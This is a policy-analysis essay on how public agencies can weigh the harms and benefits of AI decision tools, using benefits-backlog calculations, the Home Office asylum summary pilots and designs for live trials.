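Statisticians have developed two ways to count the benefits of an action while giving special importance to the people it harms. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, do this by scoring each person according to what would have happened under both options. The disability summary tool gives these scores for 1,000 files:

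| | Caseworker alone would be right | Caseworker alone would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool is right** | Harmless: 930 files, score 0 | Useful: 40 files, score +g each |
| **Tool is wrong** | Harmful: 20 files, score −l each | Useless: 10 files, score 0 |

Here g is the value of preventing an error and l is the cost of introducing one. (The paper also subtracts the cost of the treatment itself, which this table leaves out.) An ordinary comparison of error rates sets g and l equal. Someone who thinks that doing harm is worse than allowing it makes l larger. The agency should then adopt the tool only if:

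average gain ≥ (l/g − 1) × share of files harmed

The tool has an average gain of 2 percentage points and harms 2% of files. As noted earlier, it breaks even when introducing an error counts as twice as bad as leaving one, so it only just passes at that weight and fails at any higher one.

The extra weight favours whatever the agency already does. Suppose the agency already used the tool and was considering a return to caseworkers. That change would correct 20 files and spoil 40, so it would fail too. With any weight above two, the agency would keep whichever of the two it already had. The reversal test is designed to detect this pattern, so an agency that uses a heavy weight should give a moral reason for it, such as a right that the new process would put at risk.

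Ben-Michael and colleagues also show that an ordinary trial can't reveal how many people an action harms. If the agency used the tool on one random group of 1,000 files and caseworkers on another, it would learn only that the tool's error rate was 3% and the caseworkers' was 5%. The tool might harm nobody, if caseworkers would also get all 30 of those files wrong, or it might harm 30 people and help 50. Even in that worst case, the tool passes as long as introducing an error is no more than about 1.67 times as bad as leaving one. For summaries, the panel can avoid the uncertainty by having the tool and the caseworkers read the same files. It can't do that for evictions, because the same person can't wait both five months and eight months.

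The other compromise limits the number of people an action may make worse off. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) calls this number, as a share of everyone, the harm rate, and sets a ceiling on it:

probability that a person does worse under the new policy than without it ≤ α

The summary tool's harm rate of 2% would exceed a ceiling of 1%, but the agency could still use it selectively. Suppose that half of the 20 new errors, and 15 of the 40 corrections, occur in files with handwritten medical notes. If caseworkers handle those files without the tool, it introduces ten errors and prevents 25, so it meets the ceiling. Protecting the people whom the tool would have harmed in those files reduces the net gain from 20 files to 15.

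Sometimes an agency can reduce harm without giving up any benefit. In a test on choosing drug doses, *Counterfactual harm* found doses that did significantly less harm than those chosen by the usual method and were no less effective. An agency should look for such an option before it debates how much harm a benefit can justify.

An agency could also keep its harm rate within a 1% ceiling by using a terrible tool on a random 1% of files, so meeting a ceiling doesn't show that the tool is good. And the rate counts 20 people who get their money a week late the same as 20 who never get it. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore measures the size of the loss separately, as the harm value. An agency that sets a ceiling should report both the harm rate and the harm value for each group of claimants.

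### Sorting the harms

Neither compromise identifies the harms that an agency should never set against others. An agency could reasonably decide this by considering whether the person affected can find out about the harm and whether the agency can undo it in time.

| How the agency may treat the harm | Examples | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **It may be traded** | A few more weeks of waiting within the legal limit, a repeated request for a document, a misstatement that staff correct before the decision | The total harm falls, and no identifiable group does much worse |
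| **It may be traded only with compensation or appeal** | A wrong refusal of money, an underpayment, a wait beyond the legal limit | The person receives reasons, can get a quick review and receives full arrears |
| **It bars the system** | Removal to a country where the applicant may face persecution before anyone has properly considered her case, refusals without reasons or appeal, a rule the agency knows to be unlawful, unlawful discrimination, destitution that the state's own restrictions cause | No benefit to other people can justify it |

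The same error can belong in different rows, depending on whether it can be corrected. A wrong asylum refusal can be corrected if the applicant stays in the country until an independent judge hears her appeal. Without that protection, the refusal may lead to her death. Changing the appeal rules can therefore change whether an agency may use a tool at all, even if the tool's error rate stays the same.

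Back payments can't restore a home lost to eviction, so the 40 wrong refusals at Ruth's agency may not belong in the middle row, even though the agency can pay the money later. The director would have to add safeguards that work before eviction, such as emergency payments during an appeal and a review within two weeks for anyone behind on rent. The agency should actually fund these safeguards, not just note that the gains would be large enough to cover them. If it can't find the money for 40 people out of 12,000, it is asking them to bear all the harm of a change that shortens everyone else's wait.

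The bottom row also applies to the present process. If caseworkers already send refusals without reasons, the director can't reject software for doing the same and leave the letters as they are. She has to correct the letters whichever option she chooses. If every available option crosses one of these limits, she may have to use the one that crosses them least while she builds a lawful one, but she should set an end date for the interim option and not describe it as an acceptable trade-off.

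## A worked comparison for a benefits backlog

A hypothetical disability benefits agency, much larger than Ruth's, has 60,000 claims waiting. It receives 10,000 new claims a month and decides 10,000, so the backlog never shrinks. It wrongly refuses someone in 8% of its decisions. Claimants receive reasons, can appeal and get full arrears if they win, so the agency may weigh wrong refusals against delay.

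The agency has three options. It can carry on as now. It can hire caseworkers, which would raise its output to 11,000 decisions a month with the same error rate. Or it can buy an AI system that drafts decisions, which would raise output to 11,500 a month but also raise wrong refusals to 9%. These are the results over 24 months if each change takes full effect at once:

| | As now | More staff | AI |
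|---|---|---|---|
| **Decisions** | 240,000 | 264,000 | 276,000 |
| **People waiting at the end** | 60,000 | 36,000 | 24,000 |
| **Average number waiting** | 60,000 | 48,000 | 42,000 |
| **Person-months of waiting** | 1,440,000 | 1,152,000 | 1,008,000 |
| **Wrong refusals** | 19,200 | 21,120 | 24,840 |

The person-months are the average number of people waiting multiplied by 24.

The last row makes the AI look worse than it is. It shows 5,640 more wrong refusals with the AI than under the present process, but the AI also decides 36,000 more claims. Today's caseworkers would reach those claims later and wrongly refuse 8% of them, or 2,880 people. The AI's higher error rate adds the other 2,760 wrong refusals, which are 1% of its 276,000 decisions.

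### The two thresholds

The AI saves 432,000 person-months of waiting compared with the current process, or about 157 for each extra wrong refusal. Compared with hiring, it saves only 144,000 person-months, or about 52 for each extra wrong refusal.

The choice therefore depends on the trade-off rate, the number of person-months of waiting that the agency treats as equal in harm to one wrong refusal.

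| Trade-off rate | Best option | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 52 | AI | More staff | As now |
| Between 52 and 157 | More staff | AI | As now |
| Above 157 | More staff | As now | AI |

In the middle row, an assessment that compared the AI only with the present process would approve it, although hiring would do less harm.

Britain's finance ministry, HM Treasury, calls such thresholds switching values. Its *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) defines a switching value as the value a key variable would have to reach for an option to stop being value for money. In its example, a project needs an initial investment of £2 million and would break even at £2.58 million, so officials only have to judge whether costs could overrun by 29%. The benefits agency can likewise decide without knowing its exact trade-off rate, as long as it knows which row of the table applies. The Regulatory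 Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) similarly argues that analyses of American regulation can be useful without precise point estimates.

### Building a trade-off rate

A claimant who waits for a correct decision usually gets her money late. So does someone who is wrongly refused and wins on appeal. A wrongly refused claimant who never appeals loses the money for good. The agency can combine these outcomes in one formula:

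trade-off rate = [(1 − n) × m + n × d × k] ÷ s

- **m** is the number of months it takes to correct a wrong refusal.
- **n** is the share of wrong refusals that nobody ever corrects.
- **d** is the number of months of benefit that an uncorrected claimant loses.
- **k** is how many times worse it is to lose a month's benefit than to receive it late.
- **s** is the share of people in the queue who are entitled to the benefit.

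One estimate of m comes from British figures. Claimants of Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit, must ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to reconsider a decision before they can appeal. For new claims, DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) gives a median reconsideration time of 43 days in April 2026. Benefit appeals then took an average of 37 weeks, according to the Ministry of Justice, which brings the total to about ten months. In the United States the total is closer to 15 months, because reconsideration takes around six months, according to AARP, and hearings take 266 days, according to the Social Security Administration (SSA).

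An m of ten months is too long for errors corrected at reconsideration, the first review. *The cost of not getting Personal Independence Payment decisions right the first time* (2024) reports 92,200 awards changed at reconsideration and another 59,400 at appeal, for claims made in 2019/20. But m has little effect on the result, so the agency uses ten.

It uses 36 months for d because most new PIP awards to people aged 25 or over now come up for review after three years.

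The value of k depends on how much a claimant needs the money. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes that an extra pound is worth twice as much to someone with half the income, which implies that welfare rises with the logarithm of income. The Treasury uses this assumption to discount future costs and benefits, but an analyst can also apply it to a claimant's monthly budget.

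Suppose a claimant lives on £800 a month and the benefit would add £400. Losing a month's benefit lowers her welfare by ln(1,200/800), or 0.41 units. If the money arrives late and she spends it in a later month on top of that month's benefit, she regains ln(1,600/1,200), or 0.29. Her net loss from the delay is 0.12, so losing the money is about 3.4 times as bad as getting it late. This leaves out evictions and expensive debts, which can make either outcome much worse.

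The hardest input to estimate is n, because people who give up leave no record of whether they would have won. SSA's *Annual Statistical Report on the Social Security Disability Insurance Program, 2024* tracks American claims by year of application. Officials refused about 780,000 of the workers who applied in 2020 at the first medical decision. About 407,000 claims went to reconsideration, and some 195,000 of these succeeded at that stage or at a later hearing.

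That leaves about 374,000 refusals without a reconsideration. If those claimants would have won half as often as the people who persisted, about 31% of the refusals that should have been reversed never were. The share is 48% if they would have won just as often, and 8% if they would have won a tenth as often. These figures are rough, since some people won because their health had worsened after the refusal.

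British claimants also drop out. Only 34% of completed PIP reconsiderations of initial decisions lead to an appeal, although claimants win 65% of the cases that reach a hearing. Disability Rights UK drew on *Personal Independence Payment Claimant Research* (Barry, Blake and colleagues, 2018), a study of claimants' experiences for DWP, to argue that many people don't appeal because they are ill, stressed or expect to lose, so a low appeal rate doesn't show that they accept the decision.

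If the agency sets n at 30% and assumes that half the people in its queue are entitled to benefit, it gets:

trade-off rate = [0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 36 × 3.4] ÷ 0.5 ≈ 87

At 87, the AI is better than the present process and worse than hiring. It would be better than hiring if fewer than about 14% of wrong refusals went uncorrected, and worse than the present process if more than about 61% did.

The value of s is partly a moral choice. Dividing by s treats waiting as harmless to people whom the agency will rightly refuse. If their waiting counts as much as anyone's, s becomes 1, the rate drops to 44, and the comparison favors the AI over hiring. The agency should publish both results.

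It could also lower the rate by improving redress. Paying benefit during an appeal would reduce the harm of waiting for a correction, and more people could afford to persist. JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) reported that only one British benefit was paid during an appeal, and that the government was phasing it out. If such payments cut the uncorrected share from 30% to 10%, the rate would be at most 42, and the AI would beat hiring with no change to the software.

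### A rare but large fault

Suppose the AI has a 2% chance of a common-cause failure during the 24 months. The failure would make the AI wrongly refuse a further 10% of claims for six months before anyone stopped it, harming 6,900 people.

The expected number of extra wrong refusals rises by 138 (2% of 6,900) to 2,898. The thresholds fall from 157 to about 149 and from 52 to about 50. Since 87 still lies between them, the ranking stays the same. The AI would do worse than the present process on average only if the chance of the fault exceeded about 32%.

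An objection to the AI based on this fault therefore needs an argument about the fault's size and concentration. If the fault does happen, the AI causes 9,660 extra wrong refusals in total, the thresholds drop to about 45 and 15, and the agency would have done better to change nothing.

Even those figures assume the appeal system could absorb the extra cases. In Britain, 129,000 benefit and child support cases were open in June 2026. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* finds that adjournment rates in social security and immigration cases have risen since 2010 from around 10–15% to around 20–25%. If extra appeals made waits even longer, more people would probably give up.

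If the agency could stop the fault after one month, it would harm 1,150 people instead of 6,900.

### When the number of claims changes

Suppose the agency buys the AI and new claims rise to 10,500 a month. The backlog shrinks by 1,000 a month instead of 1,500. Without the AI, it would have grown to 72,000, so the saving is still 432,000 person-months. A manager who compares the results with the old backlog of 60,000 will find a saving of only 288,000.

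| New claims per month | Waiting without AI | Waiting with AI | Saving in a before-and-after comparison | True saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **9,500** | 1,296,000 | 864,000 | 576,000 | 432,000 |
| **10,000** | 1,440,000 | 1,008,000 | 432,000 | 432,000 |
| **10,500** | 1,584,000 | 1,152,000 | 288,000 | 432,000 |

The true saving stays the same because the extra claims would have arrived under either process. It depends only on how many more claims the agency decides each month, provided the queue never empties.

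In the three months to April 2026, DWP cleared 9% more new PIP claims than a year earlier, but registrations were up 15%, and the median wait rose from 14 weeks in April 2025 to 18 in April 2026. Even if a new tool had produced the whole 9% increase in clearances, a before-and-after comparison of waits would have made it look harmful.

In the United States, the opposite error is possible. The number of pending initial disability claims fell by 32% between April 2024 and April 2026, according to SSA. *In the Last Year, It's Gotten a Lot Worse* describes an Urban Institute report that linked the shrinking backlog to a 7% drop in new claims in the 2025 fiscal year and more refusals. The approval rate fell from 38.7% to 36%, according to *Social Security is Denying More Claims* (2025), a blog post by the law firm Midwest Disability. A tool introduced in those months could have received credit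 for the smaller backlog even if part of the decline came from fewer new claims.

### Costs and wrong grants

According to SSA figures, American disability offices make 276 decisions per work-year. At that pace, an agency would need about 43 extra caseworkers to make 1,000 more decisions a month. If each costs £50,000 a year, the agency would spend about £2.2 million a year. If the AI costs the same, hiring would cost about £15 for each person-month of waiting saved over two years, and the AI about £10.

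With a larger budget, the agency could hire about 65 caseworkers and match the AI's speed without its extra errors. This would cost about £2.2 million more over the two years, or roughly £790 for each wrong refusal avoided. That is less than two months' benefit for one claimant, so an agency that chooses the AI to save this money needs a good reason.

The AI may wrongly grant fewer claims than caseworkers do. If caseworkers wrongly grant 2% of claims and the AI 1.5%, using the AI would prevent 1,380 wrong grants, worth about £20 million if each would have lasted three years at £400 a month. But if 30% of the AI's extra wrong refusals go uncorrected, 828 people lose a total of about £12 million that the law entitles them to. The agency spends less in both cases, but only the £20 million is a legitimate saving.

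The AI may also make more wrong refusals and fewer wrong grants simply because it is stricter. The agency should test it with the threshold set so that it grants the same share of claims as caseworkers do. If the difference in errors then disappears, the apparent £20 million benefit came from a stricter threshold, which caseworkers could have applied too.

### Results by group

Suppose people with fluctuating conditions, such as epilepsy, make 10% of claims, and all 2,760 extra wrong refusals fall on them. Their wrong refusal rate rises from 8% to 18%, while everyone else gets a faster decision at no extra risk. This group receives a tenth of the time saved, or about 16 person-months for each extra wrong refusal, far below the trade-off rate of 87.

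The agency could have caseworkers decide these claims without the AI. If the speed gain falls by a tenth, the agency decides 11,350 claims a month and saves 388,800 person-months, with no extra wrong refusals. That is about 100,000 more than hiring saves, so this limited use of the AI beats hiring at any trade-off rate.

### Which input most deserves better data

Sensitivity analysis changes one assumption at a time to see whether the result holds. Without the possible fault, and with the AI used for every claim, it gives:

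| Assumption | Threshold against the present process | Threshold against hiring | What the AI beats at a rate of 87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original figures** | 157 | 52 | The present process |
| **AI adds 0.5 points of wrong refusals** | 313 | 104 | Both |
| **AI adds 2 points of wrong refusals** | 78 | 26 | Neither |
| **New staff start six months late** | 157 | 98 | Both |
| **AI starts six months late** | 117 | None, because hiring saves more time | The present process |
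| **Comparison covers 12 months** | 78 | 26 | Neither |

The length of the comparison period matters because each extra decision shortens the queue in every later month, so the time saved grows faster than the number of errors. A 12-month comparison therefore leaves out much of the benefit. Start dates matter for the same reason, so the agency should ask its recruiters and the supplier how often they have met past deadlines.

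The trade-off rate depends much less on m, the number of months corrections take, than on the uncorrected share. Doubling m from ten to 20 would raise the rate only from 87 to 101. Raising the uncorrected share from 10% to 50% would raise it from 42 to 132, enough to change whether the AI is better than hiring.

The agency should first get better data on the difference in wrong refusals between the AI and the caseworkers. The AI is the best option if the difference is half a percentage point but the worst if it is two points, and a test on a few hundred files can't reliably distinguish a rate of 8% from one of 9%. The agency should then find out what share of wrong refusals go uncorrected. DWP has commissioned research to fill an "evidence gap" about claimants' experience of reconsideration, but the agency also needs to hear from people who never asked for a reconsideration. It could contact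 a random sample of refused claimants who did not appeal and have an independent panel decide their claims again.

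## Testing the AI against the present process in live use

To learn how its caseworkers would use AI-written drafts, the benefits agency has to let some of them use the system on real claims and compare them with others who don't. Few agencies have done this, according to the UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025. The Home Office's 2024 pilots of its two asylum tools are among the exceptions.

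### The Home Office pilots

The Home Office tested its interview summaries in two decision-making units, for eight weeks in May and June 2024 and another eight in September and October. It tested policy search in two other units from October to December. In each pilot, some officials used the tool and others worked as usual, and both groups logged the time they spent on each case.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
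|---|---|---|
| **Officials with and without the tool** | 60 and 15, then 45 and 15 | 50 and 30 |
| **Cases logged with and without it** | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| **Average time saved per case** | 23 minutes reviewing the transcript | 37 minutes looking for country information |
| **Users' doubts** | 23% not fully confident in the summaries | 5% not confident in the tool's accuracy |
| **Quality check** | Reviewers upheld a similar share of decisions in both groups | The same |

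The 23-minute saving was 32%, so officials must have spent about 72 minutes on a transcript without a summary and about 49 with one. Only 26 of the 60 officials in the first phase answered the survey about the summaries, so the 23% who lacked full confidence were six people. Of the 26, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information. The pilots tested the two tools separately, in different units, so their time savings can't simply be added together to promise an hour per case.

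The Home Office chose the units because they were available, and its evaluation doesn't describe random assignment of officials. If the officials who had the tool were keener or more experienced, they might have been quicker even without it. For this reason, the government guidance *Quality in policy impact evaluation*, updated in May 2026, classes comparisons between unmatched groups as weak evidence of cause and effect. In the policy search pilot, at least, the two groups handled a similar mix of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum.

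To check quality, reviewers re-examined a sample of decisions from each group. They upheld a similar share in both, and none of the faults they recorded in the summary pilot involved the tool. The Home Office concluded that the tools had neither improved nor harmed decisions, but so few cases are weak evidence for that. The evaluation doesn't report the size of the sample. Even if the reviewers had checked all 429 cases in the summary pilot and made no mistakes, they would have had less than an even chance of detecting a doubling of wrong decisions from 5% to 10%.

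### What the pilots left out

Technical specialists read every summary before officials saw it. They removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. The pilot therefore tested only screened summaries. Without this screening, about 90 faulty summaries would reach officials in every 1,000 cases, and the pilot did not test whether officials would notice them.

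The screening also affects the time saving. If 9% of cases gain nothing, the average saving falls from 23 minutes to about 21, before counting the specialists' time. The true saving could be even smaller if the tool failed mainly on long or confusing transcripts, because removing those cases would have left easier ones in the test group.

Nobody measured how well officials read transcripts without the tool. An official reading 50 pages may overlook a date or confuse two arrests, and such mistakes happen under the present process whether or not anyone records them. Without a figure for these mistakes, nobody can tell whether the tool's 9% is better or worse.

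The pilots also didn't measure whether applicants received their decisions sooner, which depends on whether reading and research were causing the delay. The evaluation didn't cover appeals either. The Home Office published it in April 2025, four months after the pilots ended, when many appeals would still have been open. Even without a shared identifier between its records and the tribunal's, the department could trace the 913 logged cases by hand and count how many refusals judges overturned in each group.

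### The dispute over the rollout

Published accounts disagree about when the tools came into general use. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026), an investigation by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, reports that policy search was available to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025. The group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) gave January 2026 as the planned date for the summary tool, but in March the minister, Norris, told Parliament that it was still awaiting release. On 20 April Norris listed it among the tools in use but said in the same answer that the Home Office had not yet rolled it out. A week later Norris confirmed the rollout date as 27 April 2026.

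Between April and July, Home Office specialists checked 203 of the new summaries and failed 22% in the first review. They then reviewed 56 summaries a second time and failed 30, or 15% of the original sample, as EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports. Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9%.

Open Rights Group objects that the specialists checked only about 0.3% of the estimated 70,000 cases processed in those months. The small fraction is not a problem in itself. If the specialists picked the 203 summaries at random, the true failure rate in the first review was probably between 17% and 28%, and that range would be almost the same if the total had been 7,000 summaries instead of 70,000. How the specialists chose the summaries matters more, because they would find more faults by looking for suspicious ones than officials normally meet.

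The result of a test also depends on its definition of failure. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes a Home Office reply to a freedom of information request. A summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or if it scores badly for factual consistency. Specialists also score whether it contains the most important facts from the interview, but a low score for this doesn't make the summary fail. A summary that accurately describes an applicant's journey but leaves out her torture could therefore pass if the specialist still found it useful.

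These checks have the same gap as the pilots, since nobody marked officials' own notes by the standard applied to the AI's. There is even less evidence about policy search. In April Norris said specialists were still testing it, but by August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that testing was over.

The most detailed criticism is Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion by three barristers. They argue that the Home Office risks breaching its duty to make adequate enquiries if it doesn't assess the tools' accuracy, their effect on decisions, the risk of bias and the alternatives. They also think applicants have a right to know that officials are using AI and to see the summaries, since applicants are well placed to spot mistakes in accounts of their own interviews.

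The barristers found no published evidence that the Home Office had considered solutions without generative AI. They suggest rewriting the country notes with clearer headings, hiring or training more officials, and labelling transcripts so that officials can find each mention of torture without relying on someone else's wording. Any of these could be the best non-AI alternative. A future trial could give one group of officials a simple index to the transcript, another the AI summary, and a third neither.

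The opinion seems to misread the pilots' quality check as a test of whether both groups reached the same results in similar proportions. According to the Home Office, reviewers judged whether each decision should stand, which is a better test. But the barristers' underlying complaint still holds, because the pilots never measured how many relevant facts officials missed with and without the tool.

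The government's main answer is that people make the decisions. Norris told Parliament that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that routine quality checks cover whether they considered every document. He also said the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Task Force had reviewed and agreed the methods of both pilots. The Home Office doesn't tell applicants about the summaries because, it says, the tool is an extra aid and officials still review the full transcript.

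Illingworth points out a tension in this answer, because the 23 minutes are time that officials would have spent on the transcript, so the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. The barristers make a similar argument. A possible reply is that officials in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. An official who read the whole transcript last month may need less time to return to it and loses little by starting with a summary, while one who has never opened it loses much more. The Home Office could find out which case is more common by recording whether officials open the transcript and how long they spend on it.

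Open Rights Group also doubts that the tools have made the system faster. By its analysis, officials made about 42% fewer first decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. These figures don't show that the summary tool slowed anyone down, because new claims had fallen and policy search was already in use for part of the earlier period. *Quality in policy impact evaluation* ranks before-and-after comparisons like this one lowest. But the figures do count against any claim that the tools have visibly shortened the wait. The Home Office has made a better comparison difficult by giving the summary tool to all its caseworkers.

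Both tools were still in use in late October 2026, when the Home Office told the magazine WIRED that it had committed to publishing updated evaluations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the borders inspector had asked Open Rights Group for more information while planning his office's work for the next year, but would not confirm an inspection. Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit, but an audit of the tools alone would again leave out officials' unaided reading.

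### Recording the present process first

Following the government's own guidance would have filled much of this gap. It advises agencies to record exactly what "business as usual" involves before they introduce the AI. Once everyone uses the tool, nobody can observe how the same officials worked without it.

For interview summaries, the record should include how long officials spend on each transcript, how long applicants wait at each stage, and how often reviewers or judges overturn decisions. It should also include a test of how thoroughly officials read the transcripts. An independent panel could list the important facts in 200 transcripts, then count how many appear in the notes officials make without help. Specialists could later check the AI's summaries against the same lists.

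The agency also has to decide whose work to measure. *i.AI's approach to evaluation*, from the government's AI incubator, considers both an expert and an average worker as the standard. Since the tool would replace work done by the agency's officials, the agency should measure those officials on ordinary days with their normal caseloads. An expert with unlimited time is useful for producing lists of correct answers. *Position* (2025), a conference paper on AI testing, argues that most measurements of human performance are too loose and too poorly documented to support claims that an AI does better than people.

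The tool may also change during the test. The incubator suggests evaluating a "frozen snapshot" while developers keep improving a separate version. The agency can then be sure that its results describe one system.

### Running the tool silently

The safest live test is to run the tool on incoming cases without showing its output to anyone who decides them. Officials work as usual and the agency stores the tool's summaries. Specialists then compare each summary with the official's own notes on the same transcript.

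A bad summary can't harm an applicant if her caseworker never sees it. The comparison is also fair because the tool and the official work from the same transcript. Current cases also include problems that old test files may lack, such as a new conflict or a new interpreter. The agency does need a rule for cases where the tool finds something the official missed. If a summary mentions a threat to an applicant's life that doesn't appear in the official's notes, the agency can't withhold this to protect its experiment. It should record both versions for the study and then alert the caseworker before she decides.

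A silent test can't show how much time the tool saves or how officials will behave once they have it. An official might catch most of the tool's errors, or she might stop reading transcripts carefully. To measure those effects, the agency has to let some officials use the output.

### Random assignment

A randomised trial assigns the tool to cases or officials at random. The groups with and without the tool should be alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded, so if their results differ by more than luck would explain, the tool must be the cause. The guidance encourages this approach for AI because an agency can easily control who has access to software. If everyone already has access, the agency can instead give a random group extra training or encouragement to use the tool.

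Assigning cases at random is efficient, because the same official works both with and without the tool and her own habits affect both groups of cases equally. But an official who sees 50 summaries organised by date may start to organise her own notes the same way, which makes the tool's effect look smaller. Assigning officials at random instead of cases avoids this, but the trial then needs more cases.

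In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the court calculated a risk score for each arrested person but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The judge could follow the score or ignore it. Kosuke Imai and colleagues compared bail decisions in 1,891 cases and checked whether the defendants returned to court or were arrested again. They reported these early results in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023). Ben-Michael's team later used the trial's data in the Wisconsin bail study.

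The score made little overall difference, either to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. There were hints that, with the score, the judge was more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes. The researchers found little effect on racial differences.

This result is much less dramatic than the simulation's, in which a model's rankings could have cut crime by up to a quarter. The simulated gains came from following the model, whereas in Wisconsin a person decided how much weight to give a simple score. An agency that buys a tool to advise its officials should expect the results to depend on the officials as well as the tool.

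The trial's data were preliminary and came from one county, and the differences between men and women could be due to chance. Seeing the score in half the cases may also have changed how the judge thought about the rest. The score was assigned at random, but the judge still chose whom to release. To estimate whether the score led to more correct decisions, the researchers therefore had to assume that their records included everything relevant that influenced the judge. The simple comparison of decisions and later arrests doesn't need that assumption.

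### How many cases a trial needs

A trial can miss a real difference if it is too small. Researchers usually choose a size that gives them an 80% chance of detecting the difference they care about, which they call 80% power, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when no difference exists. For two error rates, p₁ and p₂, the approximate size is:

cases per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

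| Error rates to tell apart | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| **5% and 10%** | About 430 |
| **3% and 5%** | About 1,500 |
| **8% and 9%** | About 12,200 |

The benefits agency's choice depended on the comparison in the last row. The agency decides 10,000 claims a month, so it could collect 24,400 cases in less than three months. But if two people spent two hours each on every file, marking them would take 97,600 hours, or about 61 years of one caseworker's time. Marking enough cases to tell 5% from 10% would take about two years of one person's time.

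These figures assume that errors are independent. If the agency assigns whole officials to each group, a careless official can produce many errors in one group, and the trial needs more cases to average this out. To adjust for this, the agency multiplies the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of cases per official and ρ is the correlation between errors in two cases decided by the same person. With 20 cases per official and a correlation of 0.05, the 430 cases per group become about 840, so the agency needs 42 officials in each group. The first phase of the Home Office's summary pilot had 15 officials working without the tool.

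Using the same files for both sides can greatly reduce the work. Only files that one side gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference, so the approximate size is:

files needed = 7.85 × share of files where exactly one side is right ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

In the disability agency's 1,000 files, the tool alone was right in 40 and the caseworker alone in 20, so only one of them was right in 6% of files. To confirm the difference between 3% and 5%, the agency would need about 1,200 files in total, compared with 3,000 if it used two separate groups. Comparing both on the same files works well for a silent test of summaries. To test whole decisions this way, the agency would have to pay two officials to decide each claim, one with the tool and one without, and their ordinary disagreements would increase the number of files needed.

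Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that the tool is safe. If each group has 430 cases and an error rate of 5%, the result is still consistent with a tool that adds almost three percentage points of errors. Before the trial, the agency should decide the largest increase it could accept, and afterwards check whether the results rule out anything larger. A limit of three points would be useless to the benefits agency, which preferred the AI when it added half a point of errors but rejected it at two.

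### When both groups share a queue

Random assignment works only if the treatment of one group doesn't affect the other. Statisticians call such an effect interference, and it nearly always occurs when cases are waiting for the same staff.

Suppose two groups of caseworkers each prepare 500 decisions a month, and the same managers sign off all 1,000. One group then starts using an AI tool and prepares 600. The managers can still sign only 1,000 a month, and they take decisions in order of arrival, so they sign about 545 from the AI group and 455 from the other. The agency decides as many claims as before, and the AI group gains only by delaying the other group's claims. But a trial that compares the two groups appears to show that the tool raises output by 20%.

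Interference can also hide a benefit. If both groups of officials take claims from one queue, those with the tool finish sooner and take more claims. This shortens the wait for everyone in the queue, including people whose claims will go to officials without the tool. The average wait is then the same for both groups' claims, so the trial shows no effect on waiting.

An agency can still use such a trial to compare the minutes spent on a case or the share of errors, as long as faster work elsewhere doesn't put officials under more pressure. To measure waiting times, it should compare offices that have their own claims, staff and managers. These offices may still send appeals to the same tribunal, so the agency also has to track the tribunal's whole queue.

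### Staggered rollout

An agency that intends to give the tool to every office can still learn a lot by introducing it in stages. With 12 offices, it could draw lots for the order and start three each quarter. It could then compare the offices that have started with those still waiting. Every office eventually gets the tool, which may make managers more willing to take part.

The usual analysis, called difference-in-differences, compares changes rather than levels. Say the average wait falls from eight months to six and a half in the first three offices, and from eight to seven in the other nine. The wait fell by a month even without the tool, perhaps because fewer people applied, so the better estimate of the tool's effect is half a month, rather than the month and a half that a before-and-after comparison would give. The method assumes that waits in both sets of offices would otherwise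 have changed by the same amount. Drawing lots makes that more plausible, and the agency can use several months of earlier figures to check whether waits in the two sets had been rising and falling together.

With only three offices, one resignation or flood could account for a half-month difference. The estimate becomes more reliable as later groups start and the agency can see whether the same change follows each time. Managers may be tempted to abandon the schedule if the early results look good. That would end the comparison early and lose any chance of finding problems that take longer than a quarter to appear.

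Appeals take longer than a quarter, but the agency doesn't have to withhold the tool until every appeal is over. It can record whether each claim in the staggered period was decided with the tool, then track both groups' appeals at the tribunal after every office has switched.

### Blind double-marking

Whichever design the agency uses, reviewers who know that an AI was involved may look harder for its mistakes or excuse them more readily. In blind double-marking, two reviewers assess each case separately without knowing which group it came from.

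The agency can adapt the procedure for estimating errors in old files, mixing cases from both groups together. The main difference is that, after listing the important facts from the original evidence, each reviewer also opens the decision and records which facts the official missed or misstated. For interview summaries, the agency can retype the AI's summary and the official's notes in the same plain format and have other reviewers mark both against the same list.

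Reviewers may still recognise an AI's style, particularly if the tool drafts whole letters. The agency can test this by asking them to guess which group each case came from. If the groups are equal in size and reviewers are right about half the time, the blinding has worked. If they are right 90% of the time, the agency should report that figure and rely more on errors that leave little room for opinion, such as a wrong date or a missing arrest.

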